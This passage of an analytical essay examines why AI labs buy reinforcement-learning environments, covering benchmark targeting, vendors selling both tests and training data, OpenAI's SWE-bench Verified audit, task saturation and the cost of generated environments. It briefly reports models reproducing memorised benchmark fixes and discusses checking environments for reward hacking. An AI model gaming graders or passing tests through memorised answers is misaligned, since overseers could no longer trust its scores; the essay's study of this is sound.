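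Patel also pointed to what Google was prepared to pay for Mechanize. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the deal under discussion was worth about $1.5 billion and would give Google a non-exclusive licence to Mechanize's technology and some of its staff. It also lists Patel among Mechanize's investors, so he has a financial interest in how much labs value environments. The price is hard to reconcile with the view that environments are cheap insurance, although much of it may be for the staff. Because the licence is non-exclusive, Google wouldn't be paying mainly to keep the technology from its rivals.

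Greenblatt doubts that this much human work is necessary. He told Patel that cutting expert-made data to a quarter, by removing its last two doublings, wouldn't make a huge difference, because labs now know better which environments to build and use AI to help build them. He suggested testing this by comparing current training methods with very few experts against 2024 methods with a great many. He expects the current methods to do quite well.

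## The view that labs buy what benchmarks and customers measure

A lab can also buy environments for reasons that don't depend on any belief about transfer. It wants its next model to score well on the tests that reviewers and rivals look at, and to do work that customers will pay for. If a lab chooses environments for these reasons, its orders mostly reflect what people measure and what sells.

### Sutskever's explanation

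OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known version of this view in Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview from 25 November 2025. He was trying to explain why models that pass very hard evaluations still make silly mistakes in ordinary use. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the programmer points this out, the model brings back the first bug.

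Sutskever had two possible explanations. One, which he called more whimsical, is that RL makes models too single-minded. The other is that developers inadvertently take inspiration from evaluations when they choose what to train on. They didn't have to choose in pretraining, because they needed all the text they could get, but in RL someone has to decide which environments to build. Sutskever had heard that every company has teams producing new ones, and he thinks these teams want the scores to look great at release, so they ask what training would help. If models also generalise inadequately, this would raise the scores while leaving a lot of real work no better.

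Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, but even more so, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate variations. 虎嗅网 describes a similar practice in China, where a lab that buys 100,000 data items may turn them into 300,000 by changing their form.

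The comparison gives good reason to distrust high scores that follow heavy practice, but it doesn't show that practice fails to transfer. The second student has better prospects because doing well after 100 hours is a sign of unusual talent, which Sutskever called the "it" factor. The first student may still have become a much better programmer over those 10,000 hours. Measuring transfer would require comparing that student's other work before and after the practice.

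Sutskever also presented his account as a guess about what other companies do. He now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He thinks AI needs new research more than further scaling, and his company benefits if investors agree.

### Why targeting and narrow transfer go together

Sutskever's account combines two claims, that labs target benchmarks and that transfer is narrow. Suppose a lab trains on tasks modelled on a benchmark and raises its score by *g* percentage points. If a fraction *ρ* of the gain carries over to ordinary work, the gap between the score and the work grows by

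$$g(1-\rho)$$

If the gain *g* is 40 points, the gap grows by 30 points when *ρ* is 0.25 but by only 4 when *ρ* is 0.9. In the second case, few people would mind that the lab had aimed at the benchmark. If the lab hadn't aimed at it, *g* and the gap would both be small, however narrow transfer was.

Like Patel's December 2025 argument, this view holds that models generalise poorly. The two differ on what the purchases show, because a team that only wants a better score doesn't need any opinion about transfer. The gap alone wouldn't show how narrow transfer is either, since a 60-point gain with half of it carrying over would also produce a 30-point gap.

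Patel joked in the interview that the real reward hackers are human researchers who focus too much on evaluations. He said a lab could respond by adding environments that reward good judgment about a codebase as well as contest skill, or by looking for a training method that gets more out of each environment. The first option would mean buying even more environments.

### Vendors that sell both the test and the practice

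The most direct evidence of targeting comes from a seller. When asked how to price data in the talk that Sequoia Capital published, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said customers want to be "at the frontier on a given leaderboard". He said Mercor works backwards from what this is worth to them to set the price per task and the number of tasks. He also described pricing from costs. A task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before any margin.

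Mercor publishes its own leaderboard, APEX-Agents, which tests models on professional work such as corporate law. Foody said that training the open model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 APEX-Agents tasks, with about $500,000 of computing, raised its corporate law score from 4.7% to 26.6%, though he didn't say whether Mercor had kept the test tasks out of training. He said the model also improved on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations. If it did, some of what it learned transferred, which counts against the narrow-transfer half of Sutskever's account. But these are a vendor's figures, and both tests use professional tasks that experts wrote.

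Other vendors publish tests too. Scale AI helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. UniPat, a Chinese startup that was reportedly seeking a $2.5 billion valuation, published SaaS-Bench, which has 106 tasks in 23 business programs. Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code* discusses GBA Eval, which gives models 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, an old handheld console. The emulators usually start games well but go wrong once someone plays them, because the models barely test actual play.

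An innocent explanation for this overlap is that an evaluation and an RL environment have the same parts, so a company that can build one can build the other. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the best task makers are probably the people who create benchmarks that others use.

In November 2026, the Chinese site 虎嗅网 reported industry rumours that companies buy questions to climb leaderboards. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), published the same month, compares the business to a cram school for olympiad contestants. In its account, a data company publishes a very hard leaderboard, announces that nearly every leading model has failed it, and then sells worried model developers a training package from the same source as the test.

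Low scores help sell the data, so these companies have a reason to make their tests unfair. According to Z Finance, some graders reject correct answers reached by an unexpected route, some prompts are deliberately ambiguous, and some tasks combine several unrelated jobs. Much of this comes from unnamed insiders and concerns the Chinese market, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

Z Finance also quotes a purchasing manager who says some orders were placed because the money had already been budgeted. Rich companies had approved large budgets for chips and data at the start of the year, but advanced chips were hard to get, and buying more data seemed unlikely to make the results worse. Orders placed for this reason are not evidence for or against transfer.

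Evidence from the American market is weaker. Barber and Denain mention that Prime Intellect offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks, but its list also included AI research tasks and textbook questions. The bounties also show what Prime Intellect wanted, which may differ from what leading labs order. Coding environments used to resemble SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in real software. One founder told Barber and Denain that they were becoming more like an engineer's workplace, with GitHub, a code editor and the planning tool Linear. A lab that cared only about its SWE-bench score would have little reason to buy an environment that includes Linear.

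### When aiming at a benchmark helps

Training for a benchmark can be useful if the benchmark is good. In 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, a conversation from October 2026, the Berkeley researcher Yiyou Sun argues that AI coding improved so quickly because developers competed on many coding benchmarks, most of them easy to grade. Sun helped build Agents' Last Exam, which applies the same idea to 55 occupations using projects that professionals have done. Sun says that if the questions represent useful work, a higher score means real help with people's jobs.

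Yunzhong He, who works on post-training and evaluation at Scale AI, is more cautious in the same conversation. He says that data that improves a skill will always have something in common with a test of that skill, but that a company producing large amounts of data resembling one leaderboard may just be "bench-maxxing", or raising the score for its own sake. He says developers have to find a balance but gives no rule for doing so.

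Sun's argument works best when a benchmark covers most of what matters in a job. Programming contests don't test judgment about design, and tests of bug fixing don't cover working with colleagues. These omissions matter more when transfer is narrow, because the model won't pick up the missing skills by practising the tested ones.

### OpenAI's retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows that a popular benchmark can fail badly even after careful work. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from public Python projects and keeping 500. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same.

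OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a second team checked any fault they found. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand particular details, such as a function name the prompt never mentions | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the prompt doesn't ask for | 18.8% |
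| Other flaws | 5.1% |

The 82 problems found to be flawed make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them honestly, and all the others were sound, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

Some models also solved problems that should have been almost impossible, including 31 solved by GPT-5.2. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the prompt didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month improvement in the best score.

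OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number.

This is good evidence that the scores were inflated, but it does little to show that labs bought environments to inflate them. OpenAI attributes the inflation to the public code repositories the problems came from, which many developers use to train models. A model can learn a bug fix from them without anyone intending it. OpenAI doesn't mention purchased environments. Sutskever's account is about practice on similar problems, and a model could get plenty of that without ever seeing an answer to a benchmark problem.

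### What customers will pay for

Labs may care more about sales than about leaderboards. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that office workflows suit them perfectly. Companies spend a lot on this work, and a grader can check whether an expense report has the right total. This would explain the growth of office tasks without reference to transfer.

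According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI and Anthropic work through fields such as finance, law, cybersecurity and science in descending order of economic value. OpenAI designed GDPval similarly, starting with the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and then choosing occupations within them.

A lab that wants revenue would buy environments for these fields whatever it thought about transfer. In the earlier example, an environment costs $1 million and has an even chance of working. A lab that sees a 30% chance that its model would learn the skill without it should buy the environment if the skill is worth more than $2.9 million. If the lab puts that chance at 90%, the threshold rises to $20 million.

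| Skill | Value to the lab | Lab with *t* at 30% | Lab with *t* at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excel | $50 million | Buys | Buys |
| Customer records | $25 million | Buys | Buys |
| Insurance claims | $8 million | Buys | Doesn't buy |
| A rarely used laboratory program | $1 million | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |

Both labs start with Excel, so their first purchases show only which skills are valuable. Their purchases differ further down the list, so an observer would learn more from an order for insurance software than from one for another Excel clone, if they had some idea of what the insurance skill was worth.

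The example assumes that each environment teaches only one skill. A lab that expected broad transfer might prefer the environments that taught the most, even if no customer wanted those tasks done. Barber and Denain's interviews contain some weak evidence of this. One founder said maths tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought maths might be shrinking as a share of the work. If labs are buying less maths because it transfers poorly, they are taking transfer into account. But they could also be buying less because few customers pay for contest maths.

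### Buying tests and buying practice

Foody's figures fit the estimate that requests for RL outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. He said some leading labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor, 100 times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. At $2,000 each, they would cost $100 million a month, or 60% of Mercor's revenue in June 2026, so probably either most of the tasks cost less or such orders were unusual.

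Labs buy environments mostly for training, but this is only weak evidence that they aren't targeting benchmarks. A lab that wanted a higher SWE-bench score would order thousands of similar bug fixes to train on, and the vendor would count that order as a request for RL.

Labs pay more for each test case in an evaluation than for a training task. Stephen Yang, an engineer at Mechanize, explains that a model in RL training learns much less from each example than a human researcher does. Labs therefore buy training tasks in bulk and accept lower quality, but want evaluations with little noise because researchers' time is scarce.

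Ege Erdil, Mechanize's chief technology officer, adds that a lab uses a good evaluation far more often than a training task. A typical RL run uses each task perhaps a couple of times, because the model needs variety to generalise. But labs run evaluations on hundreds of checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model in development, and never release most of them. They often repeat each evaluation task dozens of times to detect the small differences between successive checkpoints.

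The statistics support Erdil's point about repetition. If an evaluation has 300 tasks, each of which a model passes half the time, and the lab runs every task once on two checkpoints, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. That is too large to reliably detect a real improvement of 2 points. With 24 runs per task, the standard error falls to 0.8 points, but doing this for 100 checkpoints takes 2,400 rollouts per task. At Mechanize's earlier price of $7.50 per rollout, that costs $18,000 per task, compared with $2,400 for the five training runs Mechanize assumed, so it would make little sense to save a few hundred dollars on a test case.

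The high price suggests that labs want accurate measurements for their own use, which a lab interested only in publicity wouldn't need. But evaluations also strongly influence training, because researchers use them to decide which methods and data to keep. If researchers try 50 changes and keep the five that raise the score most, the model can become too specialised for the evaluation even if none of the training tasks resemble it, and the lab's buying records would show nothing unusual.

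### What a gap in scores would show

The usual way to look for targeting is to compare a public benchmark with a private test of the same kind. That works for leaked answers, but it can miss practice on lookalike tasks. These invented scores show why:

| How the model trained | Public benchmark | New private tasks in the same format | Ordinary work of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| It saw the benchmark's answers | 80% | 60% | 55% |
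| It practised thousands of similar tasks | 80% | 78% | 55% |
| It gained broad skill | 80% | 79% | 75% |

A model that has practised similar tasks does almost as well on the private test, because the new tasks also resemble its training. Its performance drops sharply only on ordinary work. To show the kind of targeting that Sutskever describes, researchers therefore need a third test that requires the same skills in a less familiar form.

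A model may also score lower on a private test because the test is harder. Comparing several models helps check for this. If one model drops 20 points from the public test to the private one and another drops 5, a harder test can't easily explain the 15-point difference.

OpenAI's evidence from February 2026 doesn't provide this comparison. OpenAI found that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it, but didn't estimate how many points this added to any model's score. It also found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro, the test it now recommends. But the two tests contain different problems, so the difference between a model's scores on them wouldn't measure targeting either.

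Naam's comparison of benchmarks with the labs' own use of AI doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from training aimed at benchmarks, and neither does the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. The labs are much better placed to find out, because they know what each model trained on and can run public and private tests on the same checkpoints.

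## Whether the labs are buying variety or volume

A lab with a fixed budget for environments has to divide it between new kinds of work and more tasks of the kinds it already trains on. The right split depends on why the lab is buying, so the mix of orders might help distinguish the four views.

### Early and late purchases

How much one more environment adds depends on its reach and on how many environments the lab already has. A small coverage model shows how, though the model and its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose there are *N* kinds of work and each environment improves a random *r* of them. One environment misses a given kind of work with probability 1 − *r*/*N*, so *n* environments all miss it with probability (1 − *r*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is roughly *e*<sup>−*rn*/*N*</sup>. The next environment improves *r* kinds of work, and about that fraction of them are new, so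 it adds

$$r\,e^{-rn/N}$$

With 10,000 kinds of work, the formula gives these values:

| Reach *r* | Added by the first environment | Added after 100 | Added after 5,000 | Environments needed to cover 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.61 | about 23,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.0 | 0.07 | about 2,300 |
| 100 | 100 | 36.8 | about 0 | about 230 |

In this model, a lab that expects broad transfer has more reason to buy its first few environments, because each one improves more kinds of work, but less reason to buy later ones. This complicates Patel's December 2025 argument.

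The evidence for narrow transfer would be stronger if a lab kept adding unfamiliar domains when it already had thousands of environments. In the model, an environment with a reach of 1 becomes more valuable than one with a reach of 10 only after about 2,560 purchases. OpenAI had bought hundreds of copied websites by the start of 2026, but many websites resemble each other, and no lab has said how many distinct environments it owns.

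Real purchases aren't random. Labs probably start with the most valuable work, and similar environments overlap more than chance would suggest, since a copy of Uber Eats teaches little that a copy of DoorDash didn't. More seriously, in the model, a kind of work is finished after one purchase, while in practice labs go back for more tasks in the same domain because tasks lose their training value with use.

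### Why tasks wear out

Buyers mostly want tasks with pass rates from about 2–3% to 70%. One of Barber and Denain's informants described a changing stock of tasks, some at 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%. As the model improves, the impossible tasks become learnable and the easier ones drop out.

A task can keep producing some signal well above the 70% limit, because GRPO loses its signal only when every rollout in a group gets the same score. At a pass rate of 70%, all the rollouts in a group of eight succeed about 6% of the time. At 95%, that rises to 66%, but it is only 4% with groups of 64. Buyers presumably drop tasks at 70% because the same computing teaches the model more on a harder task.

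Repeating tasks also stops helping a model with new ones before it has mastered the originals. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a model that trained repeatedly on one set of maths problems. After the fifth pass, its success rate on those problems kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%, while its accuracy on a held-out test stayed at about 72%.

This helps explain why, as Mechanize's Ege Erdil says, a typical run uses each task only a couple of times. Suppose a run makes 1,000 updates to the model, with 256 tasks in each. If every task appears twice, the run needs 128,000 different tasks. The lab can use them again in other runs, but more of them are too easy for each new model.

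*Golden Goose* (2026) reports that a small model had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training on 136,000 tasks in maths, coding, logic, science and instruction following. Another 1,100 GPU-hours on the same tasks helped only marginally. Training on new tasks made from internet text worked better, especially in science, where the old collection had relatively few tasks. The new tasks also improved performance on logic puzzles they didn't cover. So training can transfer to other work and still need fresh tasks.

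Whole types of task also stop being useful. Erdil says early software environments gave the model a precise list of requirements and often graded it with a public repository's own tests. A simple instruction might be to raise the maximum password length from eight characters to 16. Such tasks were useful a year earlier, but models have become too good at them. Erdil now wants tasks in which the model has to work out some of the requirements itself.

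The same thing seems to happen in finance. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) profiles a company that sells only financial environments and counts four of the five top closed-source American labs as customers. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that the environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training. At that rate, they would become eight to 16 times as complex in two years. Wu sells the replacements, so his estimate is not neutral, but the other sources agree on the direction.

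### What lasts and what labs throw away

An environment's software lasts longer than its tasks. Wing VC warns that one-off environments "saturate quickly" and need continual refreshing, while Kourabi and Patel report that labs reuse website copies for later models. Both can be right, because a lab can keep its copy of Salesforce for years and still need harder tasks to run in it. Eventually the copy may lack the features those tasks require.

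Labs also have to collect many more tasks than they train on:

- Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks whose makers started with 450,000 code changes from GitHub and kept 21,336 tasks, or less than 5%.
- *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, started with 10,000 tasks in 1,000 generated environments, and two filters left about 2,000.
- *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes keeping a generated task only if the model solved it at least once in 100 attempts.

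Tasks that a model already solves reliably can still be useful for training. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models only on maths problems that the base model had solved in all eight attempts. Ordinary GRPO raised the larger model's average on eight tests from 35.8 to 38.7. When the model also wrote two deliberately wrong solutions to each problem, so that every group of attempts contained failures, the average reached 41.2. If this works on office tasks with much larger models, labs will need fewer replacement tasks. But useful wrong answers are harder to produce for a task like closing a company's accounts than for a maths problem.

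Large orders within one domain are very weak evidence about transfer, because the lab's model may have mastered the old tasks and need harder ones. The number of domains a lab buys environments for is better evidence, if outsiders can find it out.

### What variety adds

One study has measured variety against volume directly. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models while changing one ingredient of the training data at a time. They converted the success rate *p* on held-out tests into an error, *L* = −log *p*, and fitted the curve

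$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where *D* is the amount of the ingredient and *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the error that remains however much of it the model gets. A larger *α* means the removable part of the error falls faster. Doubling *D* multiplies that part by 2<sup>−*α*</sup>, which gives the last column:

| Ingredient | *α* | Removable error that doubling eliminates |
|---|---|---|
| "Worlds", meaning different code repositories, apps or websites | 0.44 | 26% |
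| Variants of a world with different tools, rules or graders | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% |
| Rollouts per task | 0.11 | 7% |

In one comparison, He et al. trained a coding model on 64 environments, using the same amount of compute each time. The model solved 18.0% of tasks in unseen repositories when the environments were 64 variants of a single repository, and 26.1% when they were eight variants of each of eight repositories. He et al. also found that adding tasks brought almost no improvement when there were few environments.

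This supports buying variety, but only up to a certain price. Generating a new environment cost He and colleagues about $4.10, compared with $0.18 for a task, so tasks were the better value where new variants and new tasks helped about equally. New worlds were the best value at any price up to about $40 each, but a repository with working tests probably costs more than that.

Forty dollars would buy about 220 of their tasks. At the prices labs pay, an ordinary website copy costs the same as 10 to 100 tasks, and a detailed copy of Slack costs the same as 150 to 1,500. If the same ratio held for a leading lab, ordinary websites would be a better purchase than more tasks, while the Slack copy would be better only if tasks were expensive enough. Whether the ratio would hold is very uncertain, because the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and He and colleagues stand by the order of the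 exponents but not their exact values.

Their worlds also differ less than the word "world" suggests. A second repository is a new world, but working in it is still programming. The jump from 18.0% to 26.1% shows that varied coding practice helps with unfamiliar code, but it doesn't show whether that practice helps with accounting. It does suggest why labs might pay for private code even when public code is plentiful, since a failed startup's repository supplies a new world as well as new tasks.

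Buying more, cheaper tasks can also reduce variety. Erdil and colleagues point out that a lab with a fixed budget can get many more tasks by generating them automatically, but each task then tends to be less informative and to cover a narrower range of work. A hundred thousand tasks from one generator may be less varied than a few thousand that experts wrote separately.

### The mix of domains

The most precise public figures come from developers of open models, who mostly describe tasks they made themselves. DeepSeek-V3.2 trained on these agent tasks:

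| Type of task | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | 59% |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | 29% |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | 7% |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | 5% |

DeepSeek combined volume with variety. Search and software tasks made up almost 90% of the total, but the general tasks were spread over 1,827 generated environments, with about 2.4 tasks in each. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes even more tasks in the same two fields, with 90,000 for code and 150,000 for search, alongside training in terminal use, web development and general tool use.

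The leading American labs don't publish such tables. Maths may be a shrinking share of what they buy, but Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that code was still in the highest demand, including at Anthropic, which was also expanding into computer use and biology. They also described environments for chip design, tax accounting and medical records, and said labs wanted a greater variety of domains as well as more tasks in each.

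Vendors have also raised money to meet the growing demand for training material based on office work. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a startup that pays professionals to recreate jobs in customer support, finance, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration. *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another training company will spend $1 billion on business data within 12 months. These sums show what vendors and their backers expect to sell, but the labs may order less.

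Buyers also want longer tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that the future lay in complete jobs, in which an agent works across several tabs and browsers before submitting a result. Shao describes a Halluminate task in which the model must mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The deal's terms change along the way, so the model must find the latest instructions and leave the settled provisions alone. Across 88 tasks of this general kind, the best of seven leading models averaged 51%.

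Longer tasks make variety harder to count. The contract task involves searching files, following an email discussion and editing legal text, which a vendor could have sold as three separate exercises. Labs can also combine environments they already own. Copies of twenty applications can be paired in 190 ways, so a lab might create many new tasks without entering a new domain.

One researcher at a newer lab told Barber and Denain that tasks should resemble each other and draw on common skills. Such overlap is wasteful in the coverage model, but it can be useful in training because practice on one task may raise the pass rate on the next from zero to a level where learning can start. Someone who expected no transfer would have little reason to ask for it. But this is only one researcher's preference, and it concerns transfer between similar tasks, which hardly anyone disputes.

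### What each view predicts

The growth in office-work environments fits all four views. Finance, customer support and human resources are different kinds of work, but they also have many paying customers and results that a grader can check. Kourabi and Patel report more spending on photography, music and design, which fits the variety view slightly better because these fields are harder to grade. But people also use chatbots for creative work, so labs may just want to please those users.

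Repeat buying is also a poor test, because a lab holding any of the four views may need harder tasks after its model improves. It would be more useful to know why the old tasks became easy. If new models did well on a vendor's latest financial tasks before training on any like them, their skill probably came from better pretraining or from transfer. If they did well only after training on a purchased batch, it more likely came from direct practice. Halluminate's benchmark could help distinguish these cases, but outsiders don't know which models have trained on the company's environments.

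The best way to tell the views apart would be to compare what labs pay for unusual domains, but prices by domain are private. Suppose a vendor offers an environment for restoring old maps, which almost no customer needs. A lab that expects narrow transfer, or that is buying insurance, should pay no more than the skill will earn. A lab that follows Barnett and colleagues, who want thousands of diverse environments, might pay much more because it expects the practice to improve other work. Dario Amodei told Patel that Anthropic collects RL data in order to generalise, which implies a similar willingness to pay more.

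| | Narrow transfer | Variety for broad transfer | Cheap insurance | Benchmarks and customers | Can public evidence check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of domains** | Nearly every kind of work the lab wants to sell | Many, as different as possible, until new ones stop helping | Valuable domains where the model might fall short | Domains with prominent tests or paying customers | Partly. Vendors name their fields, but labs don't publish full lists |
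| **Tasks per domain** | Many in every domain | Enough to learn from, with new domains taking priority | Enough to make the skill good enough to sell | Many where scores or sales matter, few elsewhere | For some open models, but not for the leading American labs |
| **Repeat buying after a model improves** | Continues in every domain | Shifts towards new domains, with harder tasks in old ones | Stops where the model does well without more practice | Continues while a test or market still matters | Partly. Vendors report repeat demand, but worn-out tasks could explain it on any view |
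| **Price for an unusual domain** | Up to what that skill will earn | Possibly far more than that skill will earn | Low, unless failure would be expensive | Low, unless a test or customer requires it | No. Prices by domain are private |

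## How open hubs and model-built environments change the price

A lab's spending also depends on the price of environments, which has been changing quickly. Since August 2025 anyone has been able to download environments from a large public hub, and language models can now build simple ones for less than a dollar each. A lab could therefore spend less next year even if its models were no better at transferring skills.

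### Prime Intellect's Environments Hub

On August 27, 2025, Prime Intellect opened its Environments Hub, a site where anyone can publish, download and run environments. Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) presents the site as an answer to startups that build environments only for a handful of closed labs. The company argued that open models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and private. Prime Intellect also rents out computing and training services, so free environments help bring in customers.

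Each entry is a Python package containing tasks, scoring rules and a harness, the software that connects the model to whatever it is working on. Prime Intellect's library, verifiers, handles the parts most environments share, such as running a test or connecting to RL software, so someone publishing a spreadsheet environment only has to write the tasks, tools and grader. Users install an entry with one command. According to Prime Intellect's *environments hub* documentation, the site checks each upload automatically and tracks versions.

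More than 30 researchers and companies contributed to Prime Intellect's hub during a private trial in the week before launch. Two months later the company had collected over 400 environments, about 80 of them reviewed, according to its *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025). By November 2026 its *Own Your Intelligence* page listed more than 2,500.

Prime Intellect paid for some of this growth through bounties. Beginners could earn $100 to $500 for an environment, and approved builders could earn $1,000 to $5,000 or more for a harder one. Builders who reimplemented a known benchmark had to reproduce its published scores. Even at $5,000 each, 2,500 environments would cost $12.5 million, which is within what Wing thought Anthropic was paying vendors each year. A lab that only wanted a large number of environments could have bought them for that amount.

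Prime Intellect trained its open model, INTELLECT-3, partly on community environments. Other companies use its platform to train specialised models. Ramp, a finance software company, trained one to find information in financial spreadsheets, and Prime Intellect reports that it was 4% more accurate and 27% faster than Claude Opus 4.6. Prime Intellect and Nvidia built 2,500 office tasks to train Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The model's score on the public part of AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows, rose from 34.0% to 57.7% after about 11 hours of training on 128 GPUs.

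The run used 1,408 GPU-hours. At an assumed $10 per GPU-hour, that cost about $14,000, or less than $6 for each of the 2,500 tasks. Buying those tasks at the prices labs usually pay would have cost at least $500,000. Tasks can cost far more than computing in a run this small, so cheap tasks help smaller developers most.

### OpenEnv and NeMo Gym

Meta and Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, launched OpenEnv in October 2025. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) describes it as a shared hub where each environment specifies the tools, credentials and other resources an agent needs for a task. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* lists Nvidia, Microsoft and Prime Intellect as members of the committee that governs OpenEnv, along with two environment vendors, Mercor and Fleet. Vendors have a reason to support a common format because it makes their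 paid environments easier for customers to install.

Nvidia's version is NeMo Gym. Its *Release Notes* list 17 new environments in the release that accompanied the Nemotron 3 Super model and more than 70 in the June 2026 release that accompanied Nemotron 3 Ultra. Some are public benchmarks, and Nvidia used others to train these models. Nvidia makes most of its money from the chips that people train models on, so it can afford to give environments away.

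Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Nemotron 3 Super Tops The Open-Source AI Model Chart* reports that Nemotron 3 Super was trained on 21 environment configurations, with more than 1.2 million rollouts. A few environments can therefore support a lot of training if each holds enough tasks.

But the tasks aren't always free. Every NeMo Gym environment comes with five example tasks, but Nvidia lists no public training set for the one for searching company filings. NeMo Gym can also run environments from OpenEnv and Prime Intellect's library, so adding up the three collections would count some environments more than once.

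### How a model builds an environment

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, describe the whole process in detail. They used GPT-5 to build 1,000 environments in which an agent works through software tools instead of a screen:

1. **Choose the domains.** Starting from 100 popular website names, GPT-5 described possible applications. The pipeline kept those that store and change records, such as shops and booking systems, and removed near-duplicates.
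2. **Write the tasks.** GPT-5 wrote ten for each application. In a shop, one might be to cancel an order and refund the customer.
3. **Create the data.** It designed a database with the records those tasks need. The average environment has 18.5 tables and 129 records.
4. **Write the tools.** These are functions such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. An environment has 35 on average and about 2,000 lines of code.
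5. **Write the graders.** For each task, code compares the database before and after the attempt. A judging model then reads the comparison and the record of the attempt, and gives 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise.

The pipeline ran the generated code and sent any error messages back to GPT-5, which had up to five chances to fix it. More than 85% of the databases and programs worked the first time.

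Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each grader and tested it on BFCLv3, which measures how well models use software tools. The model scored 65.9% with the combined grader, 60.0% with code alone, and 55.5% with the judging model alone.

A developer can create coding tasks by breaking working software. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an overview of these methods, describes SWE-smith, which inserts bugs into a repository until a previously passing test fails. The task is to repair the code, and the test grades the repair. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one installed repository can support thousands of such tasks.

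The next stage is to filter tasks by pass rate. Endless Terminals, a system that generates command-line tasks, gives a strong model 16 attempts at each task and discards those the model never solves. This removes about half of the tasks that survived the building stage. Developers can also remove tasks that the model solves every time. But a task that suits the strong model may still be too hard for the model in training. In Wang and colleagues' runs, 24% to 28% of tasks went unsolved throughout training.

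Developers also have to check for reward hacking. *CrossEnv* (2026) describes tests on a sample of 100 generated tasks. Leaving out a required step prevented a full score, while reordering harmless queries didn't change the score. Such tests catch only the flaws someone thought to look for. Brendan Foody said in the Sequoia Capital talk that Mercor also scores ten real rollouts per task, then has software and people check whether the scores are fair.

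### What generated environments cost

Several other projects have published their costs. *EnvScaler* (2026) also builds environments that agents use through software tools, *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) imitates graphical applications, and *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) generates websites. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares four ways of generating environments, each of which needed 194 to 210 candidates to get 100 that passed verification.

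Some of these projects report token counts instead of dollar costs. The table converts tokens to dollars at $15 per million, the price Mechanize used. That price is probably too high because input tokens usually cost less than output tokens.

| Project | What it built | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 environments, 10,000 tasks | $0.57 per environment |
| *EnvScaler* | 191 environments | $1 per environment, plus $0.06 per scenario |
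| *GUI-GENESIS* | 1,118 environments | $0.27 per environment |
| *Envs-FORGE* | 100 verified environments | $0.34 to $0.43 per environment |
| *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* | 500 environments | $0.54 per environment |
| *CrossEnv* | 100 environments, 51,566 candidate tasks | $31 per environment, or $0.06 per candidate |

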